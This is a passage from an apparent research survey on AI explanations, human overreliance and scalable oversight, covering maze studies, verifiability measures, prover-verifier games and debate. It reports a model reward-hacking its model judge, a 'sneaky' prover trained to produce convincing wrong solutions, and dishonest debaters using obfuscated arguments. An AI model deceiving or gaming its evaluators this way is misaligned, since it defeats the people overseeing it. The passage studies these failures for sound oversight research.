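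On the easy problem, people do better to solve it themselves than to rely on the AI, even without an explanation. A person who solves it alone is wrong 10% of the time, so they give the AI's wrong answer in at most 10% of the cases where it errs. An explanation can still save them effort, but it can't reduce overreliance much because overreliance is already low. This may be why explanations often make little difference on easy tasks.

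The limit on c also depends on the stakes and the AI's accuracy. Doubling B to 200 raises the limit on the hard problem from 12 to 30. Reducing the AI's error rate from 20% to 2% instead lowers the limit from 12 to 1.2, because fewer checks find an error. As AI systems become more accurate, explanations have to take less effort to check, or people will do better by not checking.

In this model, finding an error helps only if solving the problem afterwards is worth the effort. With h = 0.25, solving the hard problem takes more effort than it is worth on average, so even an effortless check would not help. This changes if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Suppose each wrong answer does 50 units of harm. Someone who spots the error and doesn't act on the answer avoids that harm, so a check is worth up to 0.2 × 50 = 10 units. For example, a patient who notices that a prescription is for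 someone else can avoid harm without knowing the right medicine.

### Imperfect checks

Real checks miss some errors and reject some right answers. Let s be the share of wrong answers that a check catches and f the share of right answers that it rejects. If the person then solves every rejected problem with accuracy h, their average gain over relying is

ps(hB − k) − (1 − p)f(B − hB + k) − c

For the hard problem, this comes to 12s − 32f − c. A check that catches 80% of errors and rejects 5% of right answers is worth making if c is less than 8. A check that catches half the errors and rejects a fifth of the right answers lowers the payoff even if c is zero. False alarms lower the payoff so much because the AI is usually right, and each one makes the person solve a problem the AI had already answered correctly.

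A check can also work perfectly but test the wrong thing. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) describes a system that had to infer a rule from worked examples and apply it to new cases. On 106 of 120 tasks, a computer confirmed that the system's rule reproduced every example. But the system solved at most 68 of those tasks, so at least 38 of the confirmed rules failed on the new cases.

### Five experiments with mazes

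Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh costs and benefits in roughly this way, and tested the idea in five studies with 731 online participants. Participants had to find which of a maze's four possible exits was the true one, with help from a simulated AI. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot tests. In these studies, the AI's route crossed a wall whenever its answer was wrong and never when it was right.

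The first study, with 340 participants, varied difficulty by using mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 cells. Half the participants saw only the AI's answer, and half also saw its route drawn on the maze. Without a route, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on small ones. On large mazes, drawn routes reduced overreliance on the AI, and an unplanned analysis found that they also raised accuracy.

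The researchers expected drawn routes to reduce overreliance on medium mazes too. The estimated effect was a reduction, but its 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true effect, included zero. They also expected the effect on large mazes to depend on participants' need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, but found no such link.

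The researchers correctly predicted that routes would make no clear difference on small mazes, but this result is weak evidence that routes had no effect. The credible interval for small mazes was wider than for medium mazes, and it included an effect as large as the one estimated for large mazes.

The second study varied how much effort checking took. Another 170 people received the route in words instead of as a line. On medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the route drawn, probably because matching each word to a step in the maze takes work. On mazes of any size, written routes were no better than no explanation. The comparison was not fully randomised, because the researchers recruited the written-route group later and reused the drawn-route results from the first study.

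The third study made errors on large mazes more obvious. For 16 people, the drawn route stopped where it hit a wall. For another 15, the route turned blue from that point on. Nobody in the blue-route group accepted a wrong answer, so overreliance was 0%, but the group was too small to show that the true rate is zero. Even if 18% of people would accept at least one wrong answer, a group of 15 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

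The blue routes also left participants little to check. A system that can mark where its route crosses a wall has already detected the error and could withhold the answer. The result therefore shows that people act on a clear warning, but not that they can find an error themselves.

In the first three studies, participants earned the same whatever they answered, so their only reasons to check were interest and a wish to do well. The fourth study paid its 114 participants a bonus of 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher. Drawn routes again reduced overreliance in large mazes, which makes this effect the best-supported finding of the five studies.

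The last study measured how much 76 people would pay for an explanation. Participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer, or 50 for solving one with its route as well. If they turned down the route, the offer for using it rose to 75 credits, and if they took it, the offer fell to 25. After five such choices, the final offer showed how much each person would give up for the route. On medium mazes, people gave up about 17 credits more for a drawn route than they did on small mazes, and about 19 credits more than they did for a written route. The second difference was worth only about 2 cents, since 100 credits were worth 10 cents on medium mazes, but it shows that people notice how much effort an explanation saves.

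Together, the studies support the claim that people check more when checking takes little effort and right answers are valuable. They do not show that people calculate the best policy. In pilot tests, small changes such as adding a progress bar, naming the AI or stating its accuracy also affected the results.

### Two kinds of difficulty

Drawn routes helped most on the hardest mazes, but highlighted words can help least on the hardest tasks. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to identify professions from short biographies. An AI suggested one of five professions, and about half the participants also saw the words that had most influenced the suggestion. The researchers measured each biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed when they classified it without the AI.

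On easy biographies, people with highlights accepted fewer wrong answers than people without them. The benefit shrank as difficulty rose and disappeared on the hardest biographies (p = 0.039 for the change). The corresponding change in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.118). Even on the easiest biographies, people who saw a wrong suggestion did worse than people who had no AI.

The two experiments made their tasks difficult in different ways. A larger maze takes longer to solve, but it still has a clear answer, and following a drawn route takes little knowledge. In the model, k rises much faster than c. A harder biography takes no longer to read but fits several professions, so the person is less likely to know the right answer (a lower h) and less able to recognise a wrong one (a lower s). A highlighted word such as "patients" does not help someone decide between a physician and a surgeon.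 Explanations are therefore most useful when solving takes a lot of work but the person can still recognise a correct solution.

### What makes an explanation slow to check

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) measured how the structure of an explanation affects how long people take to check it. The study asked 600 people whether a recommendation followed from a list of rules about an alien's preferred food or medical treatment. The rules were about an alien so that participants couldn't use what they already knew about food or medicine.

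After excluding people who made too many mistakes in practice, the researchers estimated how much time each change added to a correct response:

| Change to the explanation | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| One more item in each recommendation | 1.3 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| One more new concept | 8.4 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 seconds | 2.1 seconds |

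Lengthening an explanation from two lines to ten added about half a minute to the time people took to answer. New concepts slowed people down especially. In one example, the rules defined "windy" as a day when the alien was coughing or checking the news, then used the word in a later rule. People answered 12 to 15 seconds faster when the rules repeated the full description instead of defining a term, and they rated those explanations easier to follow, although the lines were longer. The researchers had expected the definitions to save time.

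Narayanan and colleagues found that more complex explanations had little effect on accuracy. They had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so participants mostly responded by taking longer. People who are free to skip a check might rely on the AI instead, as participants seemed to do with the written maze routes. In the later experiment by Lim, Shin and Hong, where participants had to find a faulty step in an AI's reasoning, the format of the reasoning affected accuracy too.

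The alien experiments tested only whether an answer followed from its explanation. The choice of a medicine can follow from a list of rules and still be wrong if one of the rules is false. These times therefore cover only part of the work of checking an answer.

### Partial explanations

An incomplete explanation can still make checking worthwhile, as in Fok and Weld's example of a maze with 90% of the route drawn. If checking a full route takes 3 units of effort and searching for the missing end takes another 4, the total of 7 is still below the limit of 12 for the hard problem. If a wrong route is equally likely to cross a wall at any point, the drawn part will also contain the crossing nine times out of ten. Fok and Weld did not test this.

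*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations on other tasks and for a different reason, to make people think harder. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose connections had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

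The result supports Fok and Weld's view that an incomplete explanation can help. It gives less support to leaving gaps on purpose, because any extra thought the gaps prompted did not make up for the missing information. A partial explanation is therefore mainly useful when a full one is unavailable or too long to read.

### Making people stop and think

Designers can also keep the explanation as it is and make relying on the AI less convenient. One way to do this is cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions with 199 people. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

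Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and compared possible replacements. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, so a careful person could notice that the list left something out. The table shows how people did at choosing the ingredient to replace:

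| | Right on all meals | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but on meals where the AI was wrong, participants still did much worse than people who had no AI. Accuracy over all meals did not change significantly. Judging from the averages, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain on meals where it was wrong. Participants also tended to do worst on the AI's errors when they used the designs they liked and trusted most.

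In the cost-benefit model, a 30-second wait makes relying on the AI slower without making its answer easier to check. The wait helps only if people use it to think their way to the right answer. In this experiment they often could not, because people working alone chose the right ingredient less than half the time.

Later evidence suggests that lack of thought is only part of the problem. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared several kinds of AI help, including an explanation without a recommended answer. Researchers had expected this kind to make people think more, because they have to work out the answer themselves. People did learn more when they often received it, but they also overrelied more than with other kinds. Across participants, overreliance was uncorrelated with learning (r = 0.008). The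 analysis was exploratory, but it is consistent with people thinking carefully about a misleading explanation and reaching the wrong conclusion.

It is also unclear who benefits most from these designs. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that cognitive forcing helped people more if they had a high need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of this group that chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11%. The rise from 3% to 6% among other participants was not significant. But the two groups improved about equally at choosing the ingredient alone, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

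*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* also found that people with a high need for cognition benefited more from explanations. The maze studies did not find this, and in an unplanned analysis of medium mazes, drawn routes made less difference to people with a higher need for cognition. Perhaps those people were willing to solve a medium maze even without a drawn route, and so overrelied on the AI less to begin with.

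### From mazes to paid work

Explanations work unusually well for mazes, especially in these studies, where the routes revealed every error. Vasconcelos and colleagues compare their task to a chess program that recommends a move and shows how the game might continue. But a single continuation shows only one way the opponent could reply, so it proves much less than a route through a maze.

The same researchers had first tried a more realistic task, answering questions about Wikipedia text with the AI's answer highlighted. The easy version had one paragraph and the hard version had five. They stopped both studies early because the effects did not appear to be large, and they published no overreliance figures. They suspect the hard version was too easy, because many participants said they had just skimmed or searched the text. This is plausible, but their evidence still comes entirely from mazes.

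Checking an explanation can take too much time or effort at work, even when the explanation looks short. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which doctors had no time to examine explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical testing. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article about the maze studies, Vasconcelos says that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take substantially less work to verify than doing the task. Opening a cited source also takes effort, and most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never did so.

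Recent figures give a rough idea of how long checking takes in professional work. *GDPval* (2025) compares the work of AI models with that of human experts on realistic, economically valuable tasks. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which reanalyses the results, an expert takes 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes, or 27% as long, to review a finished piece of work.

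The AI model GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft, and graders preferred its draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If an expert reviews one draft and redoes the task from scratch whenever the draft falls short, the average time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

This is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If each attempt has the same chance of success, asking for new drafts until one is good enough takes about 113.5 / 0.39 = 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast as working without AI. With a single draft, the expert saves time only if the AI succeeds more than 28% of the time, because 113.5 minutes is 28% of the 404 minutes the work takes without AI.

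These estimates depend heavily on how long it takes to fix a bad draft. An expert who can repair one in a few minutes saves far more time than one who has to start again. But if the expert reviews every draft, the work can be at most about 3.7 times as fast, even if the AI produces perfect drafts instantly. The calculation also assumes that experts never misjudge a draft. The 109 minutes is how long graders took, and someone responsible for the work may take a different amount of time.

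For programming, *Counting the Bandages* lists a 2025 study in which tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. This shows that using AI can add more time than it saves, but the figure covers the whole job, so it does not show how much of the time was spent on checking.

GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models should produce acceptable drafts more often. If 80% of drafts were acceptable, the average time would fall to about 194 minutes, and reviewing would account for 56% of it, up from 30% with GPT-5. Work would then be 2.1 times as fast as without AI, and an explanation that halved the review time would make it 2.9 times as fast. At GPT-5's success rate, the same explanation would increase the speed only from 1.12 to 1.32 times that of working without AI.

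## Models trained to convince and models trained to be checked

As AI systems become more accurate, people have fewer errors to catch, but the remaining errors may be harder to notice. One reason is that developers often train a language model by having people or other models evaluate its answers, then making it more likely to give answers like the ones they approved. This makes the errors that evaluators notice rarer, but it doesn't remove the ones they miss, because those earn as much approval as right answers.

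The surviving errors all look right to the evaluator, so they will probably look right to a user with similar knowledge. They need not be random or belong to a recognisable kind of case, and they may occur equally often in every subject.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The evaluator approves every right answer and notices 80 of the errors. The last two rows of the table show two possible results of training:

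| | Errors the evaluator notices | Errors the evaluator misses | Answers approved | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 920 | 90% |
| Most noticeable errors disappear | 10 | 20 | 990 | 97% |
| Hidden errors also multiply | 10 | 60 | 990 | 93% |

The evaluator approves 990 answers in both cases, so we can't tell from the approval rate which result training has produced. In the last row, the model is more accurate than before training, but the evaluator approves three times as many errors and catches one error in seven, down from four in five.

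Training can even lower accuracy while raising approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems. A weaker Gemini model judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of times it judged the answer correct. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answers were right, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The model had learned to influence the judge without doing better mathematics, which researchers call reward hacking.

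The judge was a language model, so this result does not show how easily the same training would mislead people. Kenton and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback encouraged convincing but factually flawed answers.

### A balanced measure of verifiability

The measure by Zhu and colleagues, described earlier, averages raters' accuracy with the justification across four groups of answers:

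| Group | AI's answer | Judgment without the justification |
|---|---|---|
| False positive (FP) | Wrong | Accepted |
| True negative (TN) | Wrong | Rejected |
| False negative (FN) | Right | Rejected |
| True positive (TP) | Right | Accepted |

If v is the raters' accuracy in a group, the overall score is

verifiability = ¼ [v(FP) + v(TN) + v(FN) + v(TP)]

The equal weights stop a rater from scoring well by accepting every answer, and a model from scoring well just because its answers were easy to judge. Suppose raters judge 80% of answers correctly without help, and the justifications neither correct any of their mistakes nor cause new ones. Their plain accuracy is still 80%, but the balanced score is ¼ (0 + 1 + 0 + 1) = 0.5, the same as guessing.

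### What happens during training

Zhu and colleagues followed two small, openly available models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through four stages of training. Each began as a base model that had only learned to predict text. Developers then trained it on examples of good answers. They next used preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers to make it more likely to produce the preferred one. The last stage was the released model.

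The table shows Tulu's results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The last two columns cover only wrong answers:

| Stage | Accuracy | Verifiability | v(FP) | v(TN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.4% | 0.737 | 0.703 | 0.897 |
| Training on examples | 65.9% | 0.854 | 0.717 | 0.872 |
| Preference optimisation | 82.2% | 0.823 | 0.602 | 0.824 |
| Released model | 88.2% | 0.839 | 0.656 | 0.830 |

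Among the wrong answers that had fooled raters without justifications, the share they caught when they saw the justifications fell from 0.717 to 0.602 after preference optimisation.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that training greatly improves accuracy but leaves verifiability unchanged or makes it worse, which their full results do not quite support. They tested both models on four sets of questions, and in all eight cases the released version scored higher overall than the base version, by 0.05 to 0.13. But the gains came mostly from right answers. Scores for wrong answers fell between training on examples and preference optimisation in 14 of 16 comparisons.

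The researchers suggest that preference optimisation makes all answers more fluent, which removes signs that something is wrong. But the errors also changed at this stage. Tulu's error rate on GSM8K fell from 34% to 18%, and the remaining errors may have been on harder problems, where raters would struggle with any justification. In the example of the 1,000 answers, hidden errors would increase under the first explanation, while noticeable errors would disappear under the second. Comparing the averages cannot distinguish between these explanations because each stage has a different set of wrong answers.

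Across seven finished models, the more accurate ones tended to be less verifiable. On GSM8K, three small models with accuracies of 75% to 88% had verifiability scores between 0.76 and 0.80. Four larger models with accuracies of 93% to 98% had scores between 0.57 and 0.65. Some wrong answers fooled raters when shown without a justification. When raters saw the justification, they caught at most 22% of these answers from each larger model, compared with 47% to 60% from each small model.

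One exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which on a set of harder mathematics problems was 90% accurate and had the highest verifiability of the seven models. The scores for the most accurate models are also less certain, because each set had only 200 questions and a model with 98% accuracy gave few wrong answers to judge.

### How well the raters represent people

The raters for these results were three small language models. To see whether the models judged as people do, Zhu and colleagues gave 40 mathematics answers to 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. Each figure comes from 152 judgments, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

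The models' accuracy rose from 55.0% without justifications to 84.8% with them. But when the models could reason before judging, they were right 85.0% of the time without justifications. The justifications may therefore have helped mainly by providing reasoning that the students, and models allowed to reason, could produce themselves.

For the main results, the researchers let the models reason about the bare answers but not about the answers with justifications, because the models' judgments matched the students' best under these settings. Agreement was still only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The results are therefore better evidence about small models as judges than about people.

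### Rewriting the explanation

Zhu and colleagues also tried rewriting justifications without changing the answers. One method, called reflect-and-rephrase, has three steps:

1. A model answers the same question several times.
2. Another model compares one of these responses with the rest and notes where they disagree.
3. It rewrites the justification to point out the doubtful steps.

This raised verifiability on both sets of mathematics problems for all three models tested, by 0.024 to 0.083. Most of the gain came from wrong answers. For example, if one attempt multiplies by 12 and the others by 10, the reader can see from the difference which step to check.

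The method did not work reliably on factual questions, where several attempts may repeat the same false belief. For these questions, the researchers used oracle-rephrase, which splits the justification into separate claims, asks a stronger model whether each one is correct, and adds visible notes to any that are false or impossible to verify. Verifiability rose by 0.026 to 0.086.

Both methods add information missing from the original justification. But with oracle-rephrase, the reader may trust the notes instead of checking the claims. The notes depend on another system having already found the error, as did the maze routes that turned blue after crossing a wall. If a stronger model is available, the reader could also ask it for the answer.

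Changing only the style did not help consistently. Numbered steps, more formal wording and shorter text each lowered verifiability on GSM8K for every model, by up to 0.080, and had small or mixed effects elsewhere. Numbering the steps makes a mistake easier to locate, but the reader still has to recognise it.

Hedging failed for a different reason. The models' confidence did not identify which answers were wrong, so hedging the least confident answers could not warn readers about the errors. Zhu and colleagues rewrote a model's least confident answers to sound uncertain, varying the share they rewrote from none to all. If the model's confidence had reflected its accuracy, hedging only some answers should have worked best. In most tests, hedging either every answer or none worked best, and the gain was usually below 0.02.

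### Prover-verifier games

Developers can also train a model to write explanations that are easier to check in the first place. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with grade-school mathematics problems and two models from the GPT-4 family. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions. A much smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be right. Training repeated these steps:

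1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the training material and start again with a fresh verifier and prover.

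The sneaky role brings out the errors that ordinary training would leave hidden, and the next verifier learns to catch them.

The game aims for completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same type. A formal proof checker gets its soundness from fixed rules, but this verifier has to learn from examples, so the researchers could only test its soundness against a limited set of attacks.

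Kirchner and colleagues then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. As a control, they trained one prover only to answer correctly. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately. Over the course of the prover-verifier game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's, and more of them were correct.

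People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The same training can therefore produce both solutions that are easy to check and errors that are hard to spot, so a clear layout is not evidence that a solution is right.

The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had between about one thousandth and one sixtieth of the prover's computing power. At one ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced weak provers. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have fixed these failures.

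### Reducing the cost in accuracy

The helpful prover was less accurate than the one trained only for right answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as about 60% and 80%. Researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. If people checked every answer from the helpful prover perfectly and solved the rejected problems with 50% accuracy, they would reach 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. They would get the same accuracy by accepting every answer from the other prover without checking.

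Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could explain the solution. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only to get right answers, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. The translator had to keep the solver's answer. They also trained the translator in a sneaky role, in which it argued for wrong answers.

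The solver was right 57.0% of the time on new problems, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A prover trained in the ordinary game scored 22.3%. Part of this gap may exist because the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its solution, which Kim and Lee mention as another possible cause of the tax.

The translations tended to become shorter and better structured, but the researchers did not test whether people found them easier to check. The experiment used small, old models. The translator keeps the solver's answers even when they are wrong, so it is useful only if the verifier, or a person, can recognise when a translation does not support its answer.

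### Debate

A person can also get help from a second model that looks for mistakes. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides who is right. The judge can be a person or a weaker model.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from programming. One AI has written a large change to a program, and another reviews it. The debate might proceed like this:

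1. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The programmer traces the calculation and defends the result.
3. The reviewer disputes one step, which uses code from a shared library.
4. The programmer cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the program runs on a different version of the library.

The judge now only has to look up which version is installed. If an argument splits into ten claims, each of these into ten more, and each of those into another ten, there are 1,000 claims at the bottom. A debate follows one path down to a single claim, so the judge may need to check only that one.

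This works if the critic picks the right path. When an objection fails, the judge learns that one objection was wrong. The failure is good evidence that the whole answer is right only if a capable critic would have found a better objection if one existed.

### Experiments with people and model judges

Debate helped people modestly in a recent set of experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes five experiments on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, with 507 participants in total. Participants chose between two statements, for example about whether US policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only explored the idea. Then they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and chose again.

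Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In a comparison group, people questioned a single AI adviser that defended one statement, which could be the false one. Their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

These figures make the benefit look more certain than it is. The debate group started 10 percentage points lower, so it had more room to improve, and people who guessed the second time would have risen to about 50%. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people were right after the debate, and if everyone had guessed, a result at least that far from half would occur about one time in six. Better evidence comes from another 127 people who read a debate before discussing it in groups. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, and guessing would very rarely produce a final score that high. The rise itself was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.118).

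Results with model judges were mixed. In one setting, Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not quite statistically significant.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible reason for such differences. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and acted as the critic, and the weaker one judged. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Adding the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points over the proposer alone in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two.

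Debate helped in three of the five pairs of critic and judge. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, the critic could point to a specific input that made a program fail, and the judge could test it. These judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. In the other two pairs, the judges tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. This explanation of when debate helps is tentative because it rests on only five pairs.

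A single critique worked as well as a full debate in these tests, so one specific objection may be more useful than a long exchange to someone with limited time.

### Training with a critic

Kenton and colleagues also used debate to prevent the reward hacking described above. They trained the same model to act as a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed close to that, whereas without debate it peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Training with the correct answers raised accuracy to 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The judge's verdicts also remained reliable for much longer with debate.

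The critic can mislead the judge too. Without a word limit, its critiques grew long and it soon won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. The researchers had told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but late in training these critics rarely did so because their reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution. An objection from such a critic therefore identifies something to check but is not evidence of an error.

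Debate became less reliable when the researchers weakened the judge so that it probably could not solve the problems itself. Letting the first model reply to the critique restored most of the accuracy. Replies did not help in this way with the stronger judge, which fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that replies made no difference. Replies may matter mainly for judges who cannot assess an objection on their own, but Kenton and colleagues tested only model judges on mathematics.

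*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes replacing the contest with a method in which the models work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate assumes that if an argument is wrong, the critic can find the mistake. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described how this assumption can fail, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can make an argument so long and complex that neither side can locate the flaw, even if both know one exists.

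Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong, but every step looks equally plausible. A critic who challenges a step at random has a 1% chance of picking the flawed one. An honest critic can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge can't tell the two cases apart. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose naturally in the early debate experiments.

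One solution is to make the first debater write out every step in enough detail for a person to judge it. But this gives up debate's main advantage, which is that the full argument doesn't have to be written out.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose changing which debater has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits the answer into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the argument contains a hidden flaw, the estimator can give many of its claims low probabilities, and the prover cannot reliably show that any particular probability is wrong, so the estimator wins when neither side can find the flaw.

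However, some correct arguments also lose. An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if its argument is "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. The researchers proved that the method works under this condition. An early version of their main theorem contained an error, which they have since corrected.

### Penalising fragile arguments

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give a newer reply in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Their method lets the critic win by showing that an argument is so fragile that a few small errors could overturn it.

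Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. The first debater says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of the 66 are not as described. A critic who checks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of exposing a false statement. Checking ten raises the chance to about 96%.

Now suppose the debater says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single mistake would overturn the conclusion, so a random check may have only a 2% chance of finding it. Under the new rules, the critic can point out this fragility and win without finding a mistake.

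Li and colleagues measure fragility with a number, ρ. If the claim is false, a critic who samples in the best way has at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a false part. Here ρ is about 4 with 66 supporting papers and 50 with 50. If the argument has d levels of claims within claims, the chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least

1/ρᵈ

With three levels and ρ = 4, one run of the procedure has a 1 in 64 chance of finding a false claim, so 300 runs would find one about 99% of the time. If every claim split into 99 others, the bottom level would contain 970,299 claims.

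This guarantee holds for each question separately, while the earlier method's guarantee holds on average over many questions. An honest first debater can always win if the answer is right and has a suitable argument, and an honest critic wins with very high probability if the answer is wrong.

However, the method rejects fragile arguments rather than making them checkable, and many sound arguments are fragile. In a chain of 100 steps where every step is necessary, one mistake can ruin the conclusion, so ρ is 100. For mathematics, a computer can check every step of a formal proof instead. For a long legal or scientific argument, the debater would need to find separate lines of evidence so that the conclusion could hold despite a few mistakes.

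Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better if it assumes nothing about human judgments except that they are yes-or-no answers. Any such method needs on the order of ρᵈ judgments to find the false claim. Doing better would require knowing something about how people's judgments relate to one another, such as which kinds of claim they tend to get wrong.

Both proofs assume that the person judges the final claim correctly. This is reasonable when the claim is about which version of a library is installed. It is less safe when the person has to weigh two plausible accounts of an unfamiliar subject, as in Carro and colleagues' experiments, where about four in ten people still chose the false statement after reading the debate.

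## Testing the claim that explanations help by enabling verification

Prover-verifier games and debate both assume that a useful explanation is one that helps someone check the answer. Fok and Weld turn this assumption into a general claim about AI-advised decisions. Their argument has three premises:

1. A person and an AI together beat either alone only if the person can separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.
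2. An explanation helps with this only if it bears on whether the answer to the case at hand is correct.
3. Most explanations in use describe how the model reached its answer, which does not let people establish whether it is correct.

If all three are true, most explanations in use do not produce complementary performance.

The premise about separating right answers from wrong ones is slightly too strong. To beat the AI, a person only has to correct more answers than they spoil, and they can do that without detecting any particular error. If an AI gives 1,000 answers and a person corrects 60 of its mistakes but changes 20 of its right answers to wrong ones, the pair gets 40 more answers right than the AI alone. In an earlier example, the AI's errors were random, but a person who answered a familiar half of the cases on their own still raised the pair's accuracy to 87.5%. Complementary performance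 therefore doesn't prove that the person verified the AI's answers.

### The table of studies

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from 25 papers. For each result, they recorded whether the explanation enabled verification and whether the pair achieved complementary performance:

| Results | Tasks | Enabled verification | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Predicting reoffending, income or apartment prices, spotting fake reviews, treating sepsis and others | No | No |
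| 3 | Judging reviews, answering logic questions, classifying images | No | Yes, but also without explanations |
| 5 | Trivia, questions about Wikipedia, mazes, two sets of multiple-choice questions | Yes | Yes |

Of the 24 explanations in the first two rows, 18 showed feature importance. This supports the premise that most explanations in use, or at least in published experiments, describe the model.

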